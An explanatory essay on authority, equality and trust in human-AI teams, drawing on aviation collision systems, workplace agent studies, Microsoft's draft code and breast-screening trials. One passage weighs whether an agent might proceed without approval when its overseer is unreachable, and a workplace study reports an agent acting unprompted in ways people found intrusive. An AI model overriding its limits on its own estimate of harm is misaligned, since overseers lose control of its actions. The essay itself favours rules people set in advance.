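The conclusion that teams don't require equality is sound, but it doesn't justify putting people in charge, because it is equally compatible with an AI captain. The committee preferred human authority on ethical and practical grounds, which someone could dispute while accepting the conclusion.

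### Override and shared control

A sceptic might say that a pilot who can override the navigator at any moment is only supervising a machine, and that "teamwork" is just a friendlier name for supervision.

A captain can also override a first officer at any moment, so being subject to override can't be enough to exclude someone from a team. The objection is stronger against a system that only follows a plan while someone watches. Tsamados and colleagues list the usual steps of such supervisory control: a person plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the experience. A machine in this position may never adjust its work to anyone.

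Tsamados and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that people and AI systems can produce control together, so it need not belong to the supervisor alone. Part of their case is that supervision often fails in practice. The US Patriot missile system has a history of attacking friendly forces and detecting targets that did not exist. After an investigation, the US Army admitted that Patriot operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. Operators who lose track in this way can't tell when to intervene, so their power to do so is of little use.

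They expected supervision to work even less well for AI systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots and agents. As they saw it in 2024, these systems process data faster than a person can follow and often fail to recognise tasks they can't do. Their behaviour is also hard to predict, so a supervisor may struggle to know what would be abnormal. The systems also depend on people to instruct them and check their output, so the person is more involved than a supervisor would be.

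Tsamados and colleagues distinguish "negative control", in which people correct a system when something goes wrong, from "positive control", in which people contribute to the system's behaviour throughout. Positive control requires team members to share an understanding of the task and of each other's abilities, tell each other about changes and faults, commit to a course of action when others need to rely on it, and develop conventions.

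The requirement of commitment shows how a machine can contribute to control. Suppose the navigator commits to a route along the coast, then sends a waypoint far inland. Because of the commitment, the pilot knows at once that something is wrong and can override the navigator in time. Without it, the pilot might take the waypoint for a sensible detour.

This answers the claim that one side must have all the control. Supervision is still needed, since somebody has to judge whether the coastal route is acceptable. Sharing control could also make accountability less clear. When a pilot and a navigator work out a bad route together over ten messages, it may be hard to tell who made the mistake. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested this approach too little in real settings for anyone to rely on it in high-risk work. They add that supervision might become the main approach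 again if developers moved to more predictable kinds of AI.

### Machines that briefly outrank people

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close. The two units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

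That night, TCAS issued instructions for the passenger jet to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who could not see these instructions, told the passenger jet to descend. Its crew followed the controller's instruction while the cargo crew followed the one from TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided.

The international rules of the time did not make it clear enough which instruction took priority. Under the current rules, pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once they report a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they are clear of the other aircraft.

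TCAS therefore outranks a trained controller for a short time, although it has very little agency. It follows fixed rules and could not do most of a controller's job. It takes precedence partly because its information is more recent and there is no time for discussion, and partly because its instructions are safe only if both crews follow them. The second reason would hold even if the controller's judgment were usually better, because two aircraft can collide if one crew follows the controller and the other follows TCAS, even when each instruction is good on its own.

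People gave TCAS this authority in advance by writing the rule, and they could take it away. Pilots still decide whether the exception for danger applies. People also remained accountable. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide over the collision.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance gives a machine more direct power. The National Academies committee describes a system in US Air Force fighters that takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. This can happen when a pilot faints in a tight turn or concentrates too hard on a target. The committee reports that the system has saved lives but may also make pilots complacent.

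Only a conscious pilot can cancel the manoeuvre, so if the pilot is unconscious, no person controls the aircraft for a few seconds. EASA wrote its scale for systems with machine learning, and none of its levels describes this arrangement well. At Level 3A, a person oversees the machine and steps in when safety requires it, whereas in the fighter the machine oversees the pilot.

Both cases support the idea that authority can go to whichever member is best placed to make a particular decision. They are weak evidence for giving an AI system broad authority, because each machine does one narrow thing, briefly, under conditions that engineers could define and test. An AI navigator with the final say on whether a mission is still worth the risk would face a much vaguer question, and would need judgment that neither TCAS nor the ground-collision system has.

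### When to waive approval

Making an AI system wait for approval costs time, but it gives a person the chance to catch errors. A simple rule can help a team decide whether the wait is worthwhile for a particular kind of decision. Let *e*₀ be the error rate without approval, *e*₁ the error rate with approval, *L* the loss from an error and *C* the cost of the delay. The average cost of a decision is *e*₀*L* without approval and *e*₁*L* + *C* with it. The team should therefore waive approval if:

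(*e*₀ − *e*₁) × *L* < *C*

Suppose 2 per cent of the route changes the navigator makes alone are wrong, compared with 1 per cent of those the pilot approves, and each error wastes $1,000. Approval prevents one error in every 100 decisions, so it saves an average of $10 per decision. The crew should keep the approval step if waiting for the pilot costs $4 in fuel, but let the navigator change the route without asking if waiting costs $15.

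The value of requiring approval for an AI system's decisions depends on how much the approver improves them. If the system is wrong 20 per cent of the time and a pilot approves everything, the approval step adds delay without preventing any errors. Removing the step would leave those errors in place, so this is a reason to replace the system or train the pilot. Approval can even raise the error rate if the approver often rejects correct decisions.

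A larger loss makes approval more valuable. With the same error rates and a loss of $10 million, approval is worth $100,000 per decision, and few delays cost that much. The exceptions are delays that can kill people. When two aircraft are seconds from a collision, waiting for a controller's approval could do as much harm as a wrong instruction.

A team can also let the AI act immediately and rely on a person to override its mistakes. Suppose the pilot can reverse a quarter of the navigator's wrong route changes before they do damage. The effective error rate without approval then falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent, and the value of approval falls from $10 to $5. Level 2B therefore makes more sense for decisions that a person can still correct after the system has acted than for dropping a load or giving an injection.

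The hardest part of using the rule is measuring the error rates. By a standard formula, a test needs about 2,300 decisions with approval and 2,300 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent. If the rates were 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, the test would need about ten times as many decisions. A crew that makes a few route changes per flight would take years to collect these data, so designers would have to rely partly on simulation.

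The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses. The operator saves fuel, while people under the flight path bear some of the risk. The rule does not settle whether those people have to agree.

### An AI agent in workplace teams

Formal rules on authority don't determine how people react when a machine tells them what to do. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent was in each team's group chat and could read shared documents, file bug reports, schedule meetings and send private messages, often without anyone asking. The researchers, who work at Google, interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July 2026.

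The agent had no formal rank, and participants disagreed about what authority it should have over people. One said some colleagues disliked being told what to do by an agent, and another said people felt "babysat" by it. Several ranked it below themselves, calling it a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice".

Others wanted it to be more assertive. One participant thought the agent should challenge people, as a good project manager would. Another wanted it to remind colleagues of unfinished tasks. A third was glad it had sent a message pointing out that their work had drifted from the team's plan.

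Feedback on people's behaviour was especially controversial. One participant said giving it was a manager's job and should never be an agent's. A manager, however, could imagine the agent usefully criticising managers when nobody else dared to. This suggests that low rank may sometimes be an advantage, because an agent has no career to lose by contradicting a manager.

The agent also affected people's work without having authority over them. It suggested a meeting between two colleagues who were only exchanging ideas, and they had to turn it down. It tagged a vice-president in 16 separate bug reports. After it privately criticised the tone of some messages, one participant felt a need to be "super positive all the time". Everyone could ignore the agent in principle, but doing so took effort and could be awkward. A team will miss this kind of influence if it only sets rules for what an agent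 may do without approval.

Authority over the agent was unclear too. One participant compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. If the pilot and the photographer both gave orders to an AI navigator, they would need a rule for conflicting orders, as the crews at Überlingen did.

Many participants thought the agent should earn its freedom to act. One compared it to a junior employee who gets easy tasks first and more power after doing them well. Another complained that "it hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". Some teams gave it only low-risk work within their own chat. But the agent's uneven abilities made its progress hard to judge. It could be excellent at finding faults in software and still misread an ordinary conversation, a combination one participant called unusual in people. The agent's success at easy tasks is therefore weaker evidence that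 it can do harder ones than a new employee's success would be.

Some participants also wanted people to keep authority for reasons unrelated to the agent's performance. One said employees are paid to make decisions. The manager thought people need some responsibilities of their own to improve and advance in their careers. A better agent would not resolve either concern and might make both more serious.

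The study describes these reactions in detail but can't show how common they are. Eleven of the 17 participants were software engineers, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. The agent's developers were among the paper's co-authors, although separate researchers conducted the interviews and withheld the raw data from the developers. The agent's mistakes wasted time and caused embarrassment but put no one in danger. In an emergency, people might accept orders from a machine more readily, as pilots do with TCAS, or they might demand far more evidence first.

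### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft proposes to settle part of the question of authority when it develops its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* of September 2026 ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond.

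Suppose an AI navigator can reach the last target only by going below the pilot's minimum altitude, and the pilot doesn't answer its request for permission. Under Microsoft's ranking, the navigator should leave the target unphotographed, which does little harm. The same ranking could do serious harm in the search for a missing hiker, if the agent needs approval to send volunteers into a new area and the search leader is out of radio contact. Under the approval rule, it might be better for the agent to go ahead, because the hiker could die during the delay.

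Still, an agent that may ignore a limit whenever it estimates that delay would do enough harm has no firm limits, and its estimate may be wrong. The search leader could instead make this calculation beforehand and permit the agent to open new areas after, say, ten minutes without contact. The agent would then be acting within human control even though nobody approved the particular decision.

So it matters whose control comes first. At Überlingen, the controller gave instructions at the time, but people who were not there made the rule that now puts TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, first. If "human control" always meant obeying whoever was giving orders at the moment, TCAS would have to yield to the controller, and two aircraft could again receive conflicting instructions. A code for AI team members therefore has to specify when a rule people made in advance overrides an order from a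 person on the spot.

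## What an equal role for AI could mean

An AI navigator could have as much authority as the pilot and still be unequal in other ways. It might have no vote on whether to accept a mission, and no court could punish it after a crash. Anyone who proposes an "equal role" for AI therefore has to say in what respect it would be equal. At least six kinds of equality are possible, and each can exist without the others.

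| Sense | Meaning | A case where it holds without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal say in discussion | A member can raise any point, and colleagues take it as seriously as anyone else's | A hospital committee has to answer an AI adviser's objections, but gives it no vote |
| Equal vote | Each member casts one vote | An AI system casts one of three votes on closing a bridge, but takes no part in the debate, and the chief engineer has a veto |
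| Equal authority | Each member can decide as much without approval as the others can | The navigator decides the altitude and the pilot decides the speed, neither could do the other's job, and only the pilot can lose a licence |
| Interchangeability | A member could do a colleague's whole job | An AI system fills in for a sick human navigator, but the pilot has to approve its routes |
| Equal accountability | Members answer for an outcome to the same degree | A company invests in a partnership and is as liable for its debts as the human partners, but leaves the business to them |
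| Equal moral standing | Harm to one member matters as much as the same harm to another | A newborn baby matters as much as the doctors treating it, but has no say in the treatment |

The examples of accountability and moral standing come from outside human-AI teams because there are no clear ones involving AI systems. No AI system can pay damages or lose a licence, and philosophers disagree about whether one could have any moral standing. Accountability also differs from moral standing, since a company can owe money but few people think it matters morally in the way a person does.

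These distinctions are useful because an argument for one kind of equality may only weakly support another. If an AI system reads X-rays as accurately as a radiologist, that is a good reason to let it do some of the reading. But the accuracy test didn't measure what the system knows about budgets or patients, so the result is little reason to let it vote on whether the hospital should buy a new scanner. The system's accuracy is also no reason to excuse the radiologist from answering for mistakes.

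### Which senses researchers have in view

Research on human-AI teams is mostly about how much say and authority AI has and whether it is interchangeable with people. *AI is Here to Stay* (Kugler and Aichroth, 2026) describes four future workplaces, and in two of them AI is more than a tool or an assistant with delegated tasks. As a "team member", it can make suggestions at any point, as a human colleague can, and people may let it lead for a while, but they still make the final decisions. The AI then has close to an equal say, but not equal authority.

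In Kugler and Aichroth's other scenario, people and AI are "equal partners". The AI has its own area of responsibility, and a company can appoint it to manage people, but humans remain legally and ethically responsible. People and AI are therefore equal in authority and rank, but not in accountability.

They attribute this scenario to research on human-autonomy teaming, which in their view gives machines independent authority to decide. That reading goes too far, because O'Neill and colleagues' definition of human-autonomy teaming also covers systems that act only after a person approves the action.

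Other researchers mean something narrower by equality. Hughes and Habli classified some experimental teams under "equanimity", meaning that people and AI could do each other's jobs and shared leadership. The National Academies committee mentioned equality mainly to say that a team doesn't require it. None of these works proposes that an AI system should be as accountable as a person, and their definitions don't include votes or moral standing.

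### Equal votes and unequal power

Suppose the three members of the photography crew vote on whether to continue to a distant last target, and the proposal needs at least two yes votes to pass. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how often each member's vote is decisive. A yes vote is decisive if the proposal passes but would fail if that member switched to no. The table lists every combination with at least two yes votes, first under simple majority rule and then with a veto for the pilot.

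| Who votes yes | Decisive under majority rule | Decisive if the pilot has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot and navigator | Both | Both |
| Pilot and photographer | Both | Both |
| Navigator and photographer | Both | Nobody, because the proposal fails |
| All three | Nobody | Pilot |

Under majority rule, each member is decisive twice, out of six decisive votes in total, so each has a third of the voting power. With the veto, the pilot is decisive three times and the other two members once each. The pilot then has 3/5 of the voting power and the others have 1/5 each, although everyone still casts one vote.

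The shares understate how much the navigator loses. If the other two are each as likely to vote yes as no, the navigator's vote decides the outcome half the time under majority rule, whenever the other two disagree. With the pilot's veto, it decides the outcome only a quarter of the time, when the pilot votes yes and the photographer votes no.

The power of a veto depends on what happens when a proposal fails. If the crew flies home unless it votes to continue, the pilot can always use a veto to bring the aircraft back but can't keep it out alone. If the crew continues unless it votes to return, the same veto lets the pilot keep the aircraft out even when both colleagues want to return.

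The Banzhaf index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, which may be badly wrong for AI systems. If the operator replaced the photographer with a second copy of the navigator's AI model, the two copies would probably vote the same way nearly every time. The pilot would still have a third of the power on the index, but the pilot's vote would almost never decide the outcome. A team that gives AI systems equal votes therefore needs a rule about how many copies can vote.

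Persuasion can have a similar effect. If the photographer always follows the navigator's advice, the navigator in effect controls two votes out of three.

### The "co-equal" proposal

A team member without a vote or any formal authority can still change what the team does. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, bases a notion of equality on this kind of influence. Jadad sorts decisions by who does the work of leading, which includes framing the problem, proposing and challenging options, redirecting the work, deciding, and answering for the result.

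The resulting scale has five positions. At one end, people work without AI, and at the other, AI works alone. In the "centaur" position, a person leads and AI helps. In the "minotaur" position, AI leads the work while people supervise it, handle exceptions or sign the result. The "co-equal" position lies between these two.

Jadad calls a team co-equal if each participant can change how the team frames the problem, what counts as evidence and what happens next, and if each treats the other as more than a source of input. He explicitly excludes equal legal authority, final accountability, moral standing and personhood from the definition.

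Jadad gives the example of a researcher and an AI system exploring a large data set over several weeks. Each can change the direction of the other's work. Suppose they want to know why a drug works better in some hospitals than in others. The AI finds that the difference follows the time of day patients take the drug, so the researcher drops the question about hospitals and studies timing. Later, the researcher notices that one hospital lists midnight as the time of every dose, and the AI stops relying on that hospital's data.

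"Equal" seems to be the wrong word for this arrangement, because Jadad's conditions set a minimum that both sides have to reach and don't require them to have the same amount of influence. If the AI redirected the work once and the researcher did so twenty times, both would have shown that they can. The researcher can also end the project or switch to a different AI model, while the AI can redirect the work only if the researcher goes along with it. A search dog that picks up a scent away from the planned route arguably meets the conditions too, since it changes both the evidence and the next step, but nobody would call it the handler's equal.

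In defence of the term "co-equal", people do call researchers "equal partners" even when one is the other's boss, meaning that both contribute ideas that matter. It would still be clearer to say that the partners can redirect each other, because a manager who hears that an AI system is "co-equal" may reasonably assume that it has a vote.

Jadad usefully warns that a decision can look human-led because a named person approves it, even though an AI system framed the problem and chose the evidence. An organisation could check for this by recording who first proposed each change of direction and whether the other side accepted it. No experiment has yet tested Jadad's framework, and Jadad accepts that the different positions may perform equally well.

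### Breast screening with two readers

Breast screening offers better evidence about equal roles, because AI has taken over part of a job that two people of the same profession used to share. In many European programmes, two radiologists examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray). If either suspects cancer, radiologists may discuss whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reader catches some cancers the first one missed but doubles the reading work. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

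*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which added an AI system as an independent reader at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. Two radiologists and the AI each labelled the mammograms of 55,581 women as normal or abnormal without seeing one another's results. If any of the three chose "abnormal", two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked.

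Since all three read nearly every mammogram, the researchers could calculate what would have happened with different sets of readers.

| First readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI would have found 11 more cancers than two radiologists, with 73 fewer recalls. The AI alone would have found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with 47 per cent fewer recalls. But even then, two radiologists would have discussed every mammogram that the AI labelled abnormal.

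The table also suggests how much weight the AI's label carried in these discussions. The AI labelled 1,898 mammograms as abnormal that both radiologists had passed as normal (6,002 minus 4,104). Discussion led to a recall in only 87 of these cases (5 per cent), compared with 40 per cent of those in which at least one radiologist had been suspicious. Of the 87 women recalled, 19 (22 per cent) had cancer, compared with 15 per cent of the women recalled from the radiologists' own findings, so the discussions may have been too strict with the AI. Dembrower and colleagues suspected that radiologists tended to dismiss the AI's findings because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing wrong.

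The trial could not establish how many of the dismissed women had cancer, because only recalled women could have a biopsy. It also could not show which set of readers would leave the fewest interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings in women whose last screening found nothing, because every woman went through the same process and there was no separate group to compare.

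### A trial in which AI assigned the readers

The MASAI trial could compare interval cancers because it randomly divided more than 105,000 Swedish women into two groups. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, the AI gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above the AI also marked suspicious areas. They could refer doubtful cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided jointly.

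After about 80,000 women had been screened, radiologists had found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group. They recalled 2.2 per cent of women in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group, and the share of false alarms was the same. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a later analysis of detection found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it.

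Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, since some might never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers is a better sign of what the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final result, 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Screening with AI also caught 80.5 per cent of all cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and cleared the same proportion of healthy women.

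The AI worked more like a supervisor who decides how many people should look at each case than like a second reader. It made the second reader unnecessary for about nine mammograms in ten, but it never gave a verdict of its own that could send a case to discussion, as a second reader does. The radiologist Wendie Berg's description of this use of AI as "replacing a human double reader", in an interview with Diagnostic Imaging (2026), is therefore only partly right.

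In MASAI, the AI controlled how much human attention each woman's mammogram received, an authority that neither human reader had. Radiologists could partly override this control by referring a case to colleagues. The AI had no vote on any mammogram, unlike the AI in ScreenTrustCAD, which had a vote but did not control human attention.

### Who settled disagreements

In both Swedish trials, radiologists made the final decision about recalls. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) examined this step more closely in a British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took old mammograms from 45,602 women and replaced the second reader's original verdict with that of an AI system from Google. When the screening centre's rules required a further decision, a pair of human readers made it, a step known as arbitration. The researchers already knew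 which women had developed cancer in roughly the three years after their mammograms.

Before arbitration, the AI and one human reader together flagged 34 per cent of the cancers that doctors found only at the next screening, three years later. Two human readers flagged 13 per cent. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8 and 6 per cent. The arbiters overruled the AI, so its apparent gain in early detection almost disappeared.

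The arbiters usually had good reason to dismiss the AI's alarms. They correctly dismissed 2,307 false alarms and wrongly dismissed alarms for 93 women who had cancer. Researchers could check the location of the cancer in 84 of these 93 women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. Unlike the human readers, the AI also did not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones.

Giving the AI an equal third vote in arbitration would probably have changed little, because under majority rule its vote would have been decisive only when the two arbiters disagreed. Giving the AI a better chance to explain its findings might have helped more, for example by having it show what kind of growth it had detected and how confident it was. Warren and colleagues suggest both changes.

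AI can also help without replacing anyone. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish study of 10,889 women in which an AI system checked mammograms after the usual two readers had finished. The AI could only request another human review, which it did for 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. Human readers looked at these mammograms again, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 from routine screening.

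### In which senses the AI was equal

The AI came closest to equality in the first reading of ScreenTrustCAD. When the two readers are one radiologist and the AI, either can send a mammogram to discussion on its own, so a woman is cleared only if both agree. Each reader's decision settles the outcome when the other flags nothing, which gives each half the power on the Banzhaf index.

| Sense | ScreenTrustCAD | MASAI |
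|---|---|---|
| Say in discussion | Limited: radiologists saw its score and markings, but could not question it | Limited in the same way |
| Vote | Equal at the first reading, none on recall | None |
| Authority | Equal in sending cases to discussion, none over recall | Chose how many radiologists read each case, none over recall |
| Interchangeability | For the first reading only | No, it did a different job |
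| Accountability | None | None |
| Moral standing | Not at issue | Not at issue |

The AI had no say in the discussion in ScreenTrustCAD, but a human reader might also be absent from it, because the hospital chose whichever radiologists were available. The AI's role was unequal because it was not eligible to be one of the two who decided on a recall, as any of the hospital's radiologists were.

After the trial, Capio Sankt Göran Hospital replaced one of the two readers with AI in routine screening. Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues (2025), in *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, asked staff there what could go wrong. Their answers help explain why an AI system may not be interchangeable with a reader whose results it matches. The staff feared that a single reader might miss a radiographer's note that a woman had felt a lump, which a second radiologist would have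 a chance to notice. Junior radiologists, who learn by reading mammograms, would also get less practice. The staff proposed a special list for women with symptoms and practice assessments on the side for juniors.

Staff also expected the remaining radiologist to feel more pressure, knowing that no other radiologist would catch the AI's mistakes at the first reading. Nearly all of them asked who would be responsible for such mistakes. Two radiologists who share the reading can also share the responsibility, but an AI that takes over half of the reading doesn't take on any of it.

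AI may eventually have more than an equal role in reading mammograms. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (2026), a cost model of the British screening programme, found that replacing both human readers with AI was likely to be the most cost-effective option. AI would then do the whole first reading, and no doctor would see most of the mammograms. Dembrower and colleagues pointed out that this would raise questions about medical responsibility and public acceptance.

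### Matching a colleague's contribution

Screening readers all do the same narrow task, so it is fairly easy to compare a person with a machine. In most jobs, a colleague's contributions are harder to separate. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026; first published as a working paper in 2025) used a field experiment at Procter & Gamble to test whether AI could provide some of the benefits of a human partner.

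The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day developing products to meet real needs of their business units, and independent evaluators judged the proposals.

People who worked alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs who worked without it. Without AI, researchers tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones, but with AI the proposals were more balanced and this difference largely disappeared. Participants who used AI also reported more positive emotions than those who worked alone without it.

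Even if the AI let one person do the work of two, it did not hold the missing partner's role. A partner from the commercial side can refuse to support a proposal, object without being asked, and defend the idea to managers a month later. The partner may also share the blame if the product fails. The AI had none of these powers or duties, and the person using it decided which of its suggestions to keep.

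Similar output can also have different causes. The AI may have supplied knowledge the absent partner would have had, or made the remaining person better at their own part of the work. The pairs may also have lost time explaining things to each other. The more balanced proposals suggest that the AI did supply some of the missing knowledge, which is an important part of what a partner contributes.

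In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, AI mainly improved the ideas themselves. It contributed less to choosing the best ones, where human judgment kept its value. The experiment used AI from before April 2025, so current systems may be better at choosing too.

A direct test would give the AI a human partner's role as well as the work. Researchers could make an AI system responsible for the commercial side of a product, let it object at any time and require its approval before a proposal goes to managers. They could then compare these human-AI pairs with human pairs over several months and record what happens when partners disagree. If the person worked around the AI's objections, its approval would be a formality, even if its ideas were good.

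## Trust in an AI team member

The pilot in the photography crew has no time to recalculate every altitude limit, so has to trust many of the navigator's figures. Giving the navigator more authority means its colleagues have to trust it more often, because they no longer approve each decision. Whether it should have that authority depends partly on how well they can tell when to trust it.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

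*Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), published in a special issue of *Interaction Studies*, sums up three workshops at which researchers from several fields compared their definitions of trust. It cites John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition, which the National Academies committee also uses. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. By this definition, a pilot who knew in advance that every limit was correct would not need to trust the navigator.

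An AI navigator's trustworthiness is the extent to which it does what its colleagues can properly expect of it. Reliance is behavior, such as the pilot flying at the altitude the navigator gives. Acceptance is the crew's willingness to work with an AI navigator.

A pilot can rely on a navigator without trusting it. The committee notes that workload, task demands and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a machine. An overloaded pilot may doubt the navigator's limit but follow it anyway because there is no time to work out another. A pilot who trusts the navigator completely may still check its figures because the operator's procedures require it.

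People's acceptance of an AI team member depends on its role. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, intensive care nurses responded to scenarios about AI and robots in their units. They objected to handing over clinical judgment and the authority to decide, but not to the technology in principle. Nurses' acceptance of an AI assistant is therefore weak evidence that they would accept an AI colleague with equal authority.

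Researchers do not always distinguish these notions. According to the committee, many studies measure trust by whether people rely on a machine or comply with it, while others use questionnaires. The two methods can give opposite results for the overloaded pilot, who follows the navigator but would rate it poorly on a questionnaire.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. People who trust a system too much use it for work it can't do well, and people who trust it too little ignore it where it would help. Trust has to match in each situation as well as on average. If an AI navigator is excellent over flat country and poor in mountains, a pilot who trusts it moderately everywhere trusts it too little over flat country and too much in mountains.

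More trust therefore helps only when people trust a system too little, but much of the research has looked for ways to increase trust. *The Role of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Teammates in Enhancing Team Performance*, a review of 37 papers, examines how transparency, explanations and ethical behaviour build it. Tielman and colleagues point out that there is much less research on how to lower trust that is too high.

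Studies that link trust to good results don't necessarily show that trust caused them. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues found that trust was related to team performance in simulated aircraft crews where a hidden person played the machine. Trust may have helped those crews perform well, but crews that were doing well also had good reason to trust the machine.

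Calibration is hard to measure. Tielman and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to compare a figure for a system's trustworthiness with questionnaire answers. If the navigator is right 90 per cent of the time and the pilot rates their trust in it at four out of five, nobody can say whether the two match. It is easier to count how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong.

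Even well-calibrated trust may not improve results. The National Academies committee cites research showing that calibrating trust makes no difference when the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, because a pilot who correctly doubts a limit may have nothing better to replace it with. The committee also describes situations in which people should rely on a machine that does a task worse than they would, because this frees them for something more important.

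### Why checking can lower the score

Suppose an AI system gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases. A user who always follows it scores 90. A second user checks every answer, corrects half of the AI's 10 errors and wrongly overturns 10 per cent of its 90 right answers. This user gains 5 cases and loses 9, so scores 86.

The second user accepts 90 per cent of the AI's right answers and only 50 per cent of its wrong ones, so their reliance varies with whether the AI is right. The first user's reliance doesn't vary, but that user scores higher. The AI gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so mistakenly correcting even a small share of the right answers lowers the score a lot.

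In general, let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the user corrects and *w* the share of its right answers that the user overturns. The user does better than someone who always follows the AI only if:

*c*(1 − *p*) > *wp*

With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, checking lowers accuracy if the user overturns more than 5.6 per cent of the AI's right answers. If the AI is right in 99 per cent of cases, the limit falls to about 0.5 per cent, or one right answer in 200. Few people judge that precisely, so a better AI makes general-purpose checking harder to justify on accuracy alone.

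The calculation assumes that overturning a right answer always produces a wrong one. This is true when a radiologist decides whether a bone is broken, but not when a pilot rejects a good route and picks another that is just as good. If the second user replaced four of the nine overturned answers with acceptable alternatives, they would also score 90. The calculation also assumes that a user who notices an error knows the right answer, which favours the second user.

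It also counts all errors equally, so 86 could still be the better score if the five errors the user corrects are the dangerous ones.

### Ability, integrity and goodwill

Tielman and colleagues describe a common model in which people judge whether to trust someone by their ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill in a particular area, integrity means keeping to principles that both people share, and benevolence means wanting to do the other person good. Psychologists developed the model for trust between people, and its parts do not apply equally well to an AI system.

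Ability applies almost unchanged. A crew can test how often the navigator's limits are safe.

Integrity applies to an AI if the word refers to conduct. The crew can ask whether the navigator keeps to an agreed route, reports its own mistakes and obeys the same limits when nobody is watching. Researchers can test this without deciding whether the navigator has moral principles. People react to a machine's conduct as well as its competence. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* describes an experiment in which pairs of participants worked with a supposed AI teammate, played by a member of the research staff. In each of three missions, the teammate did something ethical or unethical, and its unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust.

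Goodwill is the hardest to transfer. People often infer it from what a colleague gives up for them. The National Academies committee says a team member passes a "strain test" by giving up time or other resources to help a teammate, whose trust then grows. An AI navigator that spends an extra minute looking for a better camera angle gives up nothing it is known to care about, so its help is poor evidence of goodwill. Its friendly language is no better evidence, because a developer can make a bad system sound as friendly as a good one.

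It is more useful to ask whose interests the system serves. The operator might have told the AI navigator to save fuel even if some pictures suffer, and the photographer would want to know that. The committee adds that people may distrust a capable AI system because it acts on information they don't have. If the navigator abandons a target because another aircraft needs the airspace, it may look disloyal to the crew even though it is serving the wider mission well.

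Some of what looks like trust in an AI system may be trust in the people behind it. Tielman and colleagues ask whether researchers can separate the two, and whether trust in a manager carries over to an AI system the manager introduces. In their account, a person can also trust an AI system to keep to a kind of contract, such as a published set of requirements, but the obligation then falls on the developer. This seems the best way to understand integrity and goodwill in present systems. The crew judges the navigator by its conduct and holds people responsible for the aims they gave it.

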